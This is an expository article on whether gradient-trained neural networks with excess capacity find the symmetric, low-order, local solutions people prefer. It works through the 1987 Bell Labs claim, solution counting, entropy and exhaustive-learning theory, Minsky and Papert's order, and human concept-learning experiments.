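# Do Gradient-Trained Neural Networks Find the Solutions People Prefer, and Do Those Solutions Survive Small Perturbations?

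## The 1987 claim and the ideas it rests on

An artificial neural network is a program that turns inputs into outputs by passing numbers through many simple units, along connections of adjustable strength. A training procedure usually sets these strengths, adjusting them in small steps until the network gives the right outputs for a collection of examples. Nearly every procedure in use is a form of gradient descent, which researchers began to apply widely to networks with several layers in the mid-1980s.

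A network can often fit the same examples in many ways, some of which look natural to people while others look arbitrary. In 1987 a group at AT&T Bell Laboratories claimed that training does not find the natural-looking solutions when the network has more units than it needs, and that it does not usually keep a network at such a solution after a disturbance. These claims bear on what a trained network has learned beyond its examples, and on how much the result depends on chance in a single training run.

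### Layers, weights and the rule for changing them

The units in a layered network are arranged in rows. The bottom row holds the input, for instance the bits of a binary string, and the top row holds the answer. The rows between contain hidden units, whose values the training examples do not specify. Each unit above the bottom row multiplies the values of units below it by the weights of their connections, adds up the products and a constant (its bias), and applies a fixed function to the total. *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) mostly uses the logistic function, $1/(1+e^{-x})$, a smooth step from 0 to 1. Worked examples often replace it with a hard step, so that the unit is on if its weighted sum exceeds a threshold and off otherwise.

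Networks without hidden units cannot compute some rules. The standard example is exclusive-or (XOR), which takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and gives 1 when exactly one of them is 1. A single threshold unit cannot compute it. The threshold must be high enough to keep the unit off when both inputs are 0, but each input alone must raise the weighted sum above that threshold. When both inputs are 1, the sum is even higher, so the unit turns on when it should stay off.

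Training requires a set of examples with known answers (the training set) and a number that measures how wrong the network is on them (the loss). Rumelhart and colleagues used half the sum of squared errors:

$$E=\frac{1}{2}\sum_{p}\sum_{j}(t_{pj}-o_{pj})^2$$

Here $t_{pj}$ is the target for output unit $j$ on example $p$, and $o_{pj}$ is the value that the network produces. Training starts from small random weights, because hidden units with identical weights would receive identical corrections and remain copies of one another. It then changes each weight $w$ by the generalised delta rule:

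$$\Delta w=-\eta\,\frac{\partial E}{\partial w}$$

The derivative is the slope of the loss with respect to that weight, and the gradient is the list of all these slopes. Each weight moves in the direction that lowers the loss, and the learning rate $\eta$, a small positive number, sets the size of the step. The rule got its name because it extends an older "delta rule" for networks without hidden units. Today people call it gradient descent.

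Backpropagation computes the slopes in two passes. The forward pass computes every unit's value from the bottom row up. The backward pass then carries the output errors down, giving each hidden unit an error signal. This signal is the sum of the error signals of the units it feeds, weighted by the connections, times the slope of the hidden unit's own step function. The slope of the loss for any weight is, up to sign, the error signal at the upper end of the connection times the unit value at the lower end.

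This rule has no term for simplicity or symmetry. Wherever the loss is zero, the gradient is also zero and the weights stop changing, whether or not a person would find the solution natural. If training favours some exact solutions over others, the reason has to be the network's architecture, its starting weights and the path the weights take during training.

Spare hidden units had a practical advantage in 1986 because they sped up training. Yves Chauvin, a student in Rumelhart's laboratory, trained XOR networks of different sizes at a learning rate of 0.25. Networks with two hidden units needed about 245 presentations on average, and those with 32 needed about 120. Rumelhart and colleagues saw the same speed-up in virtually all their simulations. In hundreds of XOR runs, training got stuck only twice, both times with two hidden units. The weights settled at a point where the output was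 0.5 for two of the four input patterns, and further training did not improve it.

### What the Bell Labs group claimed

A year later, *Large Automatic Learning, Rule Extraction, and Generalization* (1987) set out to state precisely what such networks had achieved. The paper appeared in *Complex Systems*, volume 1, issue 5. John Denker, Daniel Schwartz, Ben Wittner, Sara Solla, Richard Howard, Lawrence Jackel and John Hopfield wrote it at AT&T Bell Laboratories in Holmdel, New Jersey, though Hopfield was also at the California Institute of Technology. Hopfield was already a central figure in the field. In a foreword to Hertz, Krogh and Palmer's *Introduction to the Theory of Neural Computation* (1991), Jack Cowan credits Hopfield's earlier papers, on a different kind of network, with starting a surge of work among statistical physicists.

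Most of the paper's abstract concerns other matters. It defines memorisation, generalisation and rule extraction, and presents as the paper's most important contribution a way to measure the entropy, or information content, of a learning task. It compares a network learning from examples to a polynomial fitted to data points. It adds that finding a suitable representation is generally an ill-posed problem, and that adding constraints to fix this still leaves a hard combinatorial search.

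Near its end, the abstract claims that a network with more resources than the task needs does not choose, from the vast number of solutions available, the "symmetric, low-order, local solutions that humans seem to prefer". It adds that the generalised delta rule and similar procedures "do not usually hold the 'human' solutions stable against perturbations". Roughly, a symmetric rule stays the same when certain inputs are swapped, a low-order rule depends on only a few inputs jointly, and a local rule combines parts that each use neighbouring inputs. As a remedy, the abstract proposes to "program" a preference for chosen symmetries into the network.

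That makes five statements:

1. When a network has excess capacity, meaning more units or weights than the smallest network that can do the task, very many solutions fit the training set.
2. People prefer solutions that are symmetric, low-order and local.
3. Training does not arrive at these solutions.
4. Training does not usually hold these solutions stable when something perturbs them.
5. Designers can build in a preference for chosen symmetries.

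Denker and colleagues hedge the statements unevenly. People only "seem" to have the preference in statement 2, and statement 4 holds only "usually", but statement 3 has no qualifier. They also join statements 3 and 4 with "indeed", as if the second reinforced the first. But statement 3 is about where training ends up after a random start, while statement 4 is about a network that is already at a human-preferred solution. Training might almost never reach such a solution and still reliably return to it after a small perturbation, just as a marble thrown onto a table seldom lands in a small, deep dent but stays there once it does.

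Statement 3 also fits poorly with what Rumelhart and colleagues had written the year before. They frequently gave a network more hidden units than it needed, saw that training left some of them idle, and so found more elegant solutions than they had previously considered. They give no counts, and their tasks were small, so this is only an impression. It does not flatly contradict the Bell Labs group, because a solution can be elegant without being one that people would have chosen, and some of these had not occurred to the researchers.

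Later work at Bell Labs tried an idea related to statement 5. *Learning and Generalization in Layered Neural Networks* (1988) reports simulations on a contiguity task in which generalisation improved systematically when each hidden unit received only part of the input. This builds in locality rather than the symmetry mentioned in the 1987 abstract, but in both cases the designer rules out some solutions before training begins.

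### Two meanings of "solution"

Denker and colleagues do not define "solution" in the abstract, and the word can mean either a function, which assigns an output to every input, or an implementation, which is a particular setting of the weights that computes the function. Two members of the group, Denker and Wittner, drew this distinction in a companion paper, *Network Generality, Training Required, and Precision Required* (1988). They imagine a very large number of copies of one network, each with different weights, and sort the copies into bins according to the truth table they compute. Each bin corresponds to a function, and every copy in the bin is an implementation of it.

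XOR shows the difference on a small scale. Networks A and B both compute it with two inputs, two hidden threshold units and one output unit. In network A, the first hidden unit detects that at least one input is on (weights 1 and 1, threshold 0.5) and the second detects that both are on (weights 1 and 1, threshold 1.5). The output unit subtracts the second from the first and has a threshold of 0.5. In network B, one hidden unit detects that only the first input is on (weights 1 and −1, threshold 0.5) and the other detects that only the second is on (weights −1 and 1, threshold 0.5). The output unit adds the two and also has a threshold of 0.5.

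| Inputs | A: at least one | A: both | B: first only | B: second only | Output of A and of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last column is the function, and the two networks share it. The middle columns differ. Network A is the textbook design, and Hertz and colleagues note that backpropagation readily finds solutions like it, though with much larger weights and only after hundreds of passes through the four examples. Network B is a two-input version of an arrangement that training produced for Rumelhart and colleagues on another task, detecting whether a six-bit string reads the same in both directions. (A two-bit string that fails this test is exactly a case where XOR gives 1.)

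Some differences between implementations are only relabelling. Denker and Wittner point out that one can renumber the hidden units in a layer, or flip a hidden unit so that it is on where it used to be off, and adjust the weights to compensate. A layer of $N$ hidden units therefore gives $N!\,2^N$ versions of the same network, or eight when $N=2$. The hidden units of B respond to different things from those of A, so B is not one of the eight versions of A.

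Rumelhart and colleagues report a case in which the designers' implementation and the trained one differed in this way. They drew an XOR network with a single hidden unit and direct connections from the inputs to the output. The hidden unit turns on when both inputs are on and suppresses the output. When they trained a network with the same layout, it reached a solution after 558 passes through the four patterns, but its hidden unit turned on when neither input was on. This only weakly supports statement 3, because the trained version is as simple as the drawn one and treats the two inputs just as evenly, so a person might have drawn either.

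When the training set contains all four input patterns, XOR is the only function that fits, so solutions can differ only in how they implement it. If the training set omits 1 1, OR, which gives 1 when at least one input is on, also has zero loss on the three remaining examples. The network's output for the missing pattern then shows which function it has learned, because XOR gives 0 and OR gives 1.

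Hertz and colleagues, whose chapter on multilayer networks draws on the 1987 paper, describe a task from it in which the input is a row of ten values, each +1 or −1, and the answer is +1 if the row contains two or more separate runs of +1s. A person reads along the row and counts runs. If the ten positions are shuffled in some fixed way, the rule becomes hard for a person to see, but the task is unchanged for a network in which every input connects to every hidden unit, because nothing in the wiring marks two inputs as neighbours. Such a network learns the ten-input version fairly quickly, but the task becomes rapidly harder as the row grows. Hertz and colleagues write that, with so little information available to the network, nobody should be surprised if it finds a "non-human solution", one that generalises in a different and perhaps equally valid way.

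Statement 3 therefore combines two claims. The first, about functions, is that a trained network will answer some unseen inputs differently from the rule that people prefer. One can test this by withholding some inputs during training and comparing the network's answers on them with the rule's. The second, about implementations, is that the network computes its rule in a way that a designer would not have chosen. This can be true even when every answer agrees with the preferred rule, so no set of test inputs will reveal it, and one has to examine the hidden units or the weights.

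The same distinction applies to statement 4. Suppose someone sets the weights to compute XOR, displaces them, and resumes training. On the function reading, the solution fails to hold if the network ends up computing a different rule. This cannot happen if the training set contains all four examples and the loss returns to zero. But if the training set omits 1 1, a displacement large enough to change the network's answer to that input leaves it computing OR, and no training example corrects the change.

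On the implementation reading, the solution fails to hold if the weights settle at new values, even if every output stays the same. This kind of failure is much easier to produce. The two-hidden-unit network has nine adjustable parameters (six weights and three biases), but the four examples impose only four conditions on them. If the units are smooth and can reach the targets exactly (Rumelhart and colleagues used 0.1 and 0.9), the settings that fit the examples generally form a continuous family. A displacement along that family keeps the loss at zero, so the gradient is also zero and training does not move the weights back.

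## How many solutions fit the same examples

Statement 1 is the easiest part of the 1987 claim to test, because it only requires counting. The number of solutions that fit a training set depends on whether we count functions or implementations, but it is very large either way.

### Counting functions

A rule on $N$ binary inputs assigns 0 or 1 to each of $2^N$ patterns, so there are $2^{2^N}$ possible rules. Four inputs give 16 patterns and 65,536 rules. Each labelled example fixes one of the 16 answers and eliminates half of the remaining rules, so eight examples leave $2^{16-8}=256$ rules. For any unlabelled pattern, 128 of these rules give 1 and 128 give 0, so the examples alone provide no reason to expect one answer over the other.

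Hertz and colleagues take 30 inputs and 1,000 examples as realistic numbers. Thirty inputs give about 1.07 billion possible patterns, and the number of rules that fit the examples is 2 raised to roughly that power. They argue that networks can still find the generalisation people want because people only consider very special rules. With $N$ inputs, an arbitrary rule takes $2^N$ bits to write down, one for each pattern, while a "reasonable" rule takes at most $N^k$ bits for some small $k$.

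The architecture also limits the choice. A single threshold unit with four inputs can compute at most 3,882 of the 65,536 rules, or about 6%, according to a formula in the same book. A network with 16 hidden units can compute all 65,536, because each hidden unit can respond to just one pattern and its connection to the output can store the answer for that pattern. It can therefore compute all 256 rules that fit the eight examples. Extra units widen the choice of functions until the network can compute every rule.

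### Counting implementations

Renumbering and flipping the hidden units, as described earlier, gives $H!\,2^H$ equivalent settings for a layer of $H$ units, or 40,320 × 256 = 10,321,920 for eight units. Many networks use hidden units with the function tanh, an S-shaped curve like the logistic function but running from −1 to 1. In a network with one hidden layer of such units, flipping a unit means reversing the signs of its incoming weights, bias and outgoing weight, which leaves the network's output unchanged because $\tanh(-z)=-\tanh(z)$.

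For some networks this count is exact. *Irreducible shallow tanh neural networks are a manifold* (Bioli, Gonnella and colleagues, 2026) builds on Héctor Sussmann's 1992 theorem that two tanh networks without redundant units compute the same function only if swapping units and flipping signs turns one into the other. A unit is redundant if its incoming or outgoing weights are all zero, or if its incoming weights and bias match another unit's, either exactly or with all signs flipped.

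Two networks compute "the same function" here if they agree on a whole region of real-valued inputs, but a task with binary inputs requires only the right outputs on the binary patterns. The two XOR networks described earlier agree on all four binary patterns, but when both inputs are 0.4, network A gives 1 and network B gives 0. The continuous family of settings that fit the examples also grows with the network. A tanh network with four inputs, eight hidden units and one output has 49 adjustable parameters. If it can meet the targets exactly, the settings that fit eight examples generally form a family with 41 dimensions, and those that fit all 16 patterns form one with 33.

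Spare units allow even more settings of the weights and biases, even when the function must stay the same on every real-valued input. Suppose a function needs only seven of the eight hidden units. The eighth can have an outgoing weight of zero and any incoming weights. It can have incoming weights of zero, so that it adds only a constant, which the output bias can cancel. Or it can duplicate another unit, so that only the sum of their two outgoing weights matters. Farrugia-Roberts (2023), in *Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks*, proved that any two settings for such a function are connected by a path of straight segments along which the output never changes.

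Even two settings that differ only by a swap of units can be connected by a path that leaves the function unchanged. A spare unit first copies the incoming weights of a working unit. The outgoing weight then shifts gradually from the working unit to the copy, which leaves the old unit spare. If the function needs at most half of the available units, seven straight segments are enough to connect any two settings that compute it. Exactly redundant settings have zero volume in the space of all weights, so a random draw would almost never produce one. But Farrugia-Roberts notes that training does not draw weights at random, and may favour such settings because they are economical.

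### Weighting each function by its volume

These counts treat every function alike, even though some functions have far more implementations than others. The entropy measure that Denker and colleagues proposed in 1987 takes this into account. Imagine drawing all the weights of a network at random, for instance uniformly between −10 and 10. The share $R_0(f)$ is the probability that the resulting network computes function $f$, or equivalently the fraction of weight space that $f$ occupies. The initial entropy, in bits, is

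$$S_0=-\sum_f R_0(f)\log_2 R_0(f)$$

If $K$ functions have equal shares, $S_0=\log_2 K$. When the shares are unequal, $2^{S_0}$ is an effective number of functions, and a function with a tiny share adds little to it.

In this picture, each training example removes the part of weight space where the network gets that example wrong. The remaining functions keep the same volumes relative to one another. The table below shows this for an imaginary network that can compute only four functions of two inputs, with XOR as the target and invented shares of weight space.

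| Function | Outputs for 00, 01, 10, 11 | Share before training | Share after the example 01 → 1 | Share after adding 11 → 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| OR | 0, 1, 1, 1 | 1/4 | 2/3 | 0 |
| First input | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 1/8 | 0 | 0 |
| XOR | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 1/8 | 1/3 | 1 |
| **Entropy (bits)** | | 1.75 | 0.92 | 0 |

The first example removes 0.83 bits. If the next example were 10 → 1, it would remove nothing, because OR and XOR both give 1 for that input. The example 11 → 0 rules out OR and leaves XOR.

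A training example with a yes-or-no answer supplies at most one bit on average, so a network with an initial entropy of $S_0$ bits needs at least about $S_0$ examples to single out one function. A completely general network with $N$ binary inputs has an entropy of $2^N$ bits if all rules are equally likely, so it needs to be trained on every possible pattern. Denker and Wittner concluded that such a network cannot generalise in any meaningful way.

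When the entropy left after training is zero, only the target function remains, and the network answers every unseen input correctly. A large entropy means the network may have learned any of many functions, but the success rate also depends on how closely those functions match the target. After the first example in the table, OR has a share of 2/3 and agrees with XOR on three of the four patterns, so the average success rate over all patterns is 83%. If OR were replaced by a function that gives 0 only for 10, which agrees with XOR on just one pattern, the entropy would be the same but the average success rate would be 50%.

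### Solla's contiguity experiments

In the 1988 contiguity experiments mentioned earlier, Sara Solla of the Bell Labs group tested whether lowering the initial entropy improves generalisation. The task was to classify a row of bits by the number of separate runs of 1s. Solla lowered the entropy by restricting each hidden unit's receptive field, the group of neighbouring inputs connected to it. Generalisation improved, which *Learning and Generalization in Layered Neural Networks* attributes to the lower entropy.

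*Accelerated Learning in Layered Neural Networks* (Solla, Levin and Fleisher, 1988), a follow-up from the same year, mainly compared the usual squared error with a logarithmic loss. Its networks had ten inputs, ten hidden units and one output, and had to separate the 330 patterns with two runs from the 462 with three. The training set contained 50 patterns of each kind. Solla and colleagues trained from ten random initial settings for each receptive-field width, and counted an output as correct only if it was within 0.1 of the target. The table gives average results on unseen patterns for the networks that fitted every training example.

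| Inputs per hidden unit | Correct with squared error (%) | Correct with logarithmic error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 100 |
| 3 | 95 | 91 |
| 4 | 90 | 81 |
| 5 | 73 | 74 |
| 6 | 68 | 68 |

With three or more inputs per hidden unit, every run produced a network that fitted all 100 training examples. Many of these networks made mistakes on unseen patterns, which shows that they had learned functions other than the intended one.

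Solla and colleagues also describe a hand-designed solution. Each hidden unit detects a 0 followed by a 1, which marks the left edge of a run, and the output unit counts the edges. This solution needs only two inputs per hidden unit, and a network with wider receptive fields can reproduce it by setting the extra weights to zero. So the wider networks could have computed the right rule, but training usually produced a different one. This supports statement 3 on the function reading, at least for this task. Training the narrowest networks often got stuck before it had fitted the examples. Counting those failed runs lowers their score with squared error from 100% to 83%.

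A rough calculation fits the entropy explanation. Denker and Wittner estimated that a weight has about $\log n$ useful bits when its unit has $n$ incoming connections. If we use base-2 logarithms and ignore biases, the networks in the table have about 53 bits of adjustable information at width 2 and 188 at width 6. One hundred yes-or-no examples supply at most 100 bits, which could be enough for the narrow network but not for the wide one.

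However, narrowing the receptive fields lowers the entropy while keeping the correct function, because the task happens to depend on neighbouring inputs. If each hidden unit instead received two inputs from distant positions, the entropy would also be low, but the network could no longer implement the hand-designed solution. The experiment therefore shows that a restriction suited to the task helps, but it cannot isolate the effect of entropy.

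### Exhaustive learning

Two years later, in *Exhaustive Learning*, Schwartz, Samalam, Solla and Denker (1990) replaced the single entropy number with a fuller description. They explored all the networks of a given kind, with weights restricted to two values, and calculated how well the networks that fit the examples perform on average.

Their theory uses the generalisation ability $g$ of a function, which is the probability that it agrees with the target on a randomly chosen input. A function with ability $g$ survives $p$ independent random examples with probability $g^p$, so poor functions disappear quickly. Let $\rho_0(g)$ be the share of weight space with ability $g$ before training. The average ability of the networks that survive $p$ examples is then approximately

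$$G(p)=\frac{\sum_g g^{p+1}\rho_0(g)}{\sum_g g^{p}\rho_0(g)}$$

A distribution fixed before training therefore determines the whole learning curve. For the four invented functions above, the formula gives a success rate of 0.50 with no examples, 0.66 with one and 0.77 with two.

The formula assumes that every training set of a given size leaves about the same volume. This is badly wrong in the invented example, where 00 → 0 removes nothing while 11 → 0 removes seven-eighths of the volume. Averaging directly over the four possible first examples gives 0.77 instead of the formula's 0.66. The assumption is better when the training set is small compared with the number of possible inputs and no single example matters so much. Hertz and colleagues report that Schwartz and colleagues tried the method on the task of detecting two or more runs, with 9 to 11 inputs. The predicted curves had the right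 shape, but their values differed somewhat from those calculated directly.

The theory also predicts two kinds of learning curve. If there is a gap between perfect functions and the next best ones, the error falls exponentially with the number of examples $p$. If some functions are arbitrarily close to perfect, the error falls only in proportion to $1/p$.

In *Can neural networks do better than the Vapnik-Chervonenkis bounds?*, Cohn and Tesauro looked for these curves in networks trained by backpropagation. The error fell exponentially when the task was to decide whether more than half of 50 binary inputs were 1. It fell roughly as $1/p$ when the inputs were real numbers and the task was to decide whether their sum exceeded 25. Two harder tasks that required hidden units showed the same contrast, though less clearly.

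Despite this apparent success for the theory, Cohn and Tesauro (1992), in *How Tight Are the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Bounds?*, found no evidence of the gap that was supposed to cause the exponential curves. Their earlier paper had considered another explanation, an "inductive gap", in which training tends to avoid nearly perfect functions even though they exist. If so, the curves would depend on how training moves through weight space as well as on the volumes.

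### Why the number of solutions does not predict the outcome

Exhaustive learning treats a trained network as a random draw from all the weight settings that fit the examples. Hertz and colleagues doubted this because a training run follows a path from its starting weights, and the learning rule may favour some regions over others. If it does, we can't determine which solutions training reaches from their number or volumes.

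Solutions differ greatly in the volume of weight space they occupy. Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025) note in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* that if one solution tolerates changes twice as large as another in each of $N$ weights, the region around it has $2^N$ times the volume. With only 100 weights, that is a factor of about $10^{30}$. Solutions with small individual volumes can still fill much of the space if there are enough of them. Other researchers have found that simple functions tend to occupy especially large shares of the space.

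Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, tested whether training amounts to a random draw. They trained networks to recognise handwritten digits, with each weight restricted to +1 or −1. The smallest network had 75,958 weights. They also ran a random walk through weight space that avoids combinations of training and test accuracy it has already visited often, because drawing random networks until one fits hundreds of examples would take far too long. The walk let them estimate how many weight settings have each combination, and hence the test accuracy of a typical network that fits all the training examples.

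| Training examples | Typical network that fits them (% correct on test set) | Network trained by gradient descent (% correct on test set) |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5 | 58.7 |
| 300 | 66.6 | 83.2 |
| 600 | 75.0 | 88.5 |

These figures are for the smallest network. Gradient descent found much better solutions than a random draw would, so it did not sample the networks that fit the examples in proportion to their volume. Its advantage shrank from 30 percentage points to 13.5 as the training set grew. Pakman and colleagues saw a similar decline in most of their other comparisons. Volume may therefore predict what training finds better when there are many examples, at least in networks of this kind.

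## What people prefer: symmetric, low-order and local rules

Testing whether people prefer symmetric, low-order and local rules requires exact definitions of those terms, which come from work on an older machine, the perceptron. In *Linearly Unrecognizable Patterns*, Minsky and Papert (1967) analysed perceptrons that compute many small yes-or-no tests on the inputs and pass the results to a single threshold unit.

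### Three definitions

A rule is symmetric under a set of transformations if applying any of them to the input never changes the rule's answer. Minsky and Papert consider permutations, which rearrange the inputs. "More than half of the bits are 1" is symmetric under every permutation. Rumelhart and colleagues trained a network on the mirror rule, "the string reads the same in both directions", which is symmetric under reversal but not under most other permutations. So whether a rule is symmetric depends on which transformations we consider.

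The order of a rule is the smallest number $k$ for which a perceptron can compute it using tests that each depend on at most $k$ inputs. In symbols, the answer is yes exactly when

$$\sum_{\varphi}\alpha_\varphi\,\varphi(x)>\theta$$

where each $\varphi$ is a test, $\alpha_\varphi$ is its weight and $\theta$ is the threshold. AND and OR have order 1 for any number of inputs, because a weighted sum of single inputs is enough. XOR has order 2, since it needs a product of two inputs: $x_1+x_2-2x_1x_2>\frac{1}{2}$. Minsky and Papert proved that products of inputs are the only tests one ever needs. The order is therefore the lowest degree of a polynomial that exceeds the threshold exactly when the answer is yes.

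Locality concerns the distance between inputs. Minsky and Papert call a perceptron diameter-limited if each test uses only inputs within a fixed distance of one another. In a row of bits, a test on $w$ neighbouring bits depends on at most $w$ inputs, so a rule built from narrow windows also has low order. But a low-order rule need not be local. The mirror rule has order 2, and the pairs it compares include the first and last bits.

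### Counting clumps of 1s

The Bell Labs task of counting runs of 1s, also called clumps, has a solution with all three properties. Each clump ends at a 1 followed by a 0, so the number of clumps in a row of $n$ bits is

$$C(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}x_i(1-x_{i+1})$$

with the bit after the last one taken as 0. In the row 0110100, the only 1s followed by a 0 are in positions 3 and 5. These two terms equal 1, the other five equal 0, and the answer is 2. Multiplying out the brackets gives the number of 1s minus the number of neighbouring pairs of 1s, which is 3 − 1 = 2.

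Each term depends on two neighbouring bits, so the formula is local and has degree 2. The rule "there are at least two clumps" holds when the formula's value is above 1.5. With four or more bits, no order-1 rule can replace it. The rows 1010 and 0101 have two clumps each, while 1100 and 0011 have one each. In each pair, every position is 1 in exactly one row, so a weighted sum of single bits adds up to the same total for both pairs. The sum therefore can't be above a threshold for both rows of one pair and at or below it for both rows of the other.

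The formula is also symmetric in two ways. Reversing the row leaves the count the same, and the same term appears at every position. However, the count can change when the bits shift and wrap around the end of the row. For example, 1000001 has two clumps, but moving its last bit to the front gives 1100000, which has one.

### Rules that have only some of the properties

Parity is the property of having an odd number of 1s. It is symmetric under every permutation of the bits and takes one short sentence to state, but it has the highest possible order. Minsky and Papert prove this by taking any polynomial that decides the parity of $n$ bits and averaging it over all rearrangements of the bits. The average still decides parity, because rearranging the bits never changes the answer. Its value depends only on $m$, the number of 1s, and its degree in $m$ is no higher than the original degree. As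 $m$ goes from 0 to $n$, the value must cross the threshold $n$ times, so the degree must be at least $n$.

Parity is not local either. Choose two bits so far apart that no test depends on both, and set all the others to 0. Turning on one of the two bits then changes the total by the same amount whether the other is on or off, so the totals with both on and both off have the same sum as the two totals with just one on. But parity requires the totals with just one bit on to exceed the threshold and the other two not to, so the sums cannot be equal. The same argument applies to "exactly one bit is 1" and, with the answers reversed, to the mirror rule.

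| Rule for a long row of $n$ bits | Symmetric under | Order | Local? |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than half are 1 | every permutation | 1 | yes |
| At least two clumps | reversal | 2 | yes |
| Same in both directions | reversal | 2 | no |
| Exactly one is 1 | every permutation | 2 | no |
| Odd number of 1s | every permutation | $n$ | no |

A high-order rule can still be easy for some kinds of machine. Minsky and Papert describe a network that computes parity with one hidden layer of $n$ units. The first unit turns on when the row contains more than 0 ones, the second when it contains more than 1, and so on, and the output alternately adds and subtracts the units' values. Each hidden unit computes an order-1 rule. A person can also compute parity by reading along the row and remembering only whether the count of ones so far is odd or even.

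Low order also doesn't guarantee that a rule looks natural. The rule "the figure is in one piece or contains a hole" looks odd but has order 2. Minsky and Papert remark that low-order recognition often has "the character of a 'trick'". Whether a figure is all in one piece is an everyday idea, but they proved that the order needed to decide it grows without limit as the grid gets finer.

### Which rule people infer from examples

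In *Generalization by humans and multi-layer adaptive networks* (1988), Pavel, Gluck and Henkle tested statement 2 directly by giving 78 Stanford undergraduates examples that fit several rules and seeing how they classified new cases.

The students imagined they were medical interns learning to tell two invented diseases apart. A patient's chart listed four symptoms, each with two possible values, such as tense or relaxed muscles. The students trained on eight of the 16 possible charts. In the table, each chart is four bits and the diseases are A and B.

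| Training charts for A | Training charts for B |
|---|---|
| 1111 | 0010 |
| 1100 | 0001 |
| 0111 | 1010 |
| 1000 | 0101 |

The students saw one chart at a time, made a diagnosis and then learned the correct answer. Training ended when a student got 32 diagnoses right in a row, or after a fixed number of trials. The students then diagnosed all 16 charts, including the eight new ones, without feedback.

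The matching rule, "A if the last two symptoms match", fits the training charts and is XOR with the answers reversed. The switching rule also fits. It uses the first symptom when the third is 0 and the second symptom when the third is 1, and gives A if the symptom used is 1. Both rules have order 2, yet they disagree on all eight new charts. No order-1 rule fits the training charts, by the same argument as in the clump example, because each symptom is present exactly once across the A charts 0111 and 1000, and exactly once across the B charts 1010 and 0101. Preferring the lowest order therefore doesn't settle the choice between matching and switching.

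Pavel, Gluck and Henkle give a second account of the experiment in *Constraints on Adaptive Networks for Modeling Human Generalization*. They report that 39 students learned the training charts and that 15 of these answered the new charts as the XOR rule would. (The first account gives 40 and 16.) If the 39 students had chosen at random among the 256 possible sets of answers, the expected number matching XOR would have been 0.15, so 15 is about a hundred times the chance level. Just 14 of the 256 sets accounted for 85% of the students' choices.

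But 24 of the 39 did not use XOR. People who had perfectly learned the same eight charts disagreed about new ones, which is a serious problem for any claim that there is a single human solution. The experiment also can't show a preference for local rules, because Pavel and colleagues randomised the order of the symptoms on the charts for each student, so the two symptoms in the XOR rule were often not next to each other.

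The students' errors suggest where the disagreement came from. Either of the first two symptoms, used alone, gives the right diagnosis for six of the eight training charts, and even the students who ended with XOR began by relying on these symptoms. While learning, however, they were less likely than the others to give the same wrong diagnosis at least four times in a row. The students who never learned the task were systematically applying incorrect rules rather than guessing.

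### People compared with the smallest networks

Pavel and colleagues then asked whether limiting a network to the fewest possible hidden units would make it generalise as people do. This was plausible because the smallest network can compute the fewest functions. They used linear programming to list every solution instead of training networks, and counted two solutions as different if some hidden unit responded differently to at least one training chart.

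The smallest network that fits the eight charts has two hidden units. It has 18 solutions, which give eight different sets of answers to the new charts. Only three of these sets also occurred among the students: XOR, its exact opposite on the new charts, and a rare third pattern. The opposite set is the same as the switching rule's answers.

Pavel and colleagues judged that chance alone would produce this much overlap, which seems too pessimistic. Even if all 39 students had given different sets of answers, eight generalisations chosen at random from the 256 possibilities would match only about 1.2 of them on average. The actual overlap of three is somewhat higher, but no student gave the network's other five generalisations. Larger networks could reproduce more of the students' answers, but they could also produce more that no student gave. Limiting the number of hidden units therefore does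 not reproduce the human preference.

This led Pavel and colleagues to look at starting weights instead. They proposed a procedure called reversed learning, which has three steps:

1. Train a network on all 16 charts until it gives one particular student's final answers.
2. Train it on the eight training charts only, using that student's early answers as targets, to find a nearby state that matches how the student began.
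3. Train it from there on the correct diagnoses for the eight charts, and compare its answers to all 16 with the student's.

In preliminary tests, this often produced starting weights that favoured the student's solution. Starting weights can therefore favour a solution even when the training examples do not. The tests do not show that ordinary training would find the student's solution, because the experimenters had already trained the network on it in step 1. The method also assumes that training will return to a solution if it starts close enough, which roughly contradicts statement 4 for human-preferred solutions.

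### Which rules people learn easily

Other experiments measure how hard it is to learn a rule when only one rule fits the examples. In 1961, Roger Shepard, Carl Hovland and Herbert Jenkins studied rules on three binary features. The rules that make four of the eight possible objects positive examples fall into six types, counting rules as the same if they differ only by renaming features or swapping their values. Type I was easiest, type II came next, types III to V were about equally difficult and type VI was hardest.

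In 2000, Feldman proposed in *Minimization of Boolean complexity in human concept learning* that a rule's difficulty depends on the length of its shortest logical formula. The formula can use only "and", "or" and "not", and its length is the number of times it mentions a feature. The table gives Feldman's lengths for rules on features $a$, $b$ and $c$, and the order of each rule.

| Type | A rule of this type | Feldman's length | Order |
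|---|---|---|---|
| I | $a$ is off | 1 | 1 |
| II | $a$ and $b$ match | 4 | 2 |
| III | if $c$ is off, $a$ is off; if $c$ is on, $b$ is off | 6 | 2 |
| IV | at most one feature is on | 6 | 1 |
| V | $a$ is off, unless $b$ and $c$ are both on, in which case $a$ is on | 6 | 2 |
| VI | an even number of features are on | 10 | 3 |

Feldman's lengths match the difficulty ranking exactly, but order and symmetry do not. Type IV has order 1 and is symmetric under every permutation of the features, yet people find it harder than type II, which has order 2 and is symmetric only under swapping $a$ and $b$. If people generally preferred low-order, symmetric rules, they would find type IV easier.

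To test the idea more widely, Feldman had 215 people learn rules from a set of 41 types with three or four features. They saw all the possible "amoebas" on a screen, sorted into examples and non-examples, and then classified each one from memory. Accuracy fell as the rule's formula got longer, and was higher when the smaller group was labelled as examples. Together, these two factors explained about half the variation in accuracy.

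The exact match for the six types is weaker than it looks, because Feldman found the formulas with approximate methods and two of them can be shortened. The type III rule in the table can be written as "not $a$ and not $c$, or not $b$ and $c$", which has length 4. Type IV can be written as "not $a$ and (not $b$ or not $c$), or not $b$ and not $c$", which has length 5. The shorter type III formula is the same length as type II's, although people find type II easier. The obvious remaining difference is that type II involves only two features.

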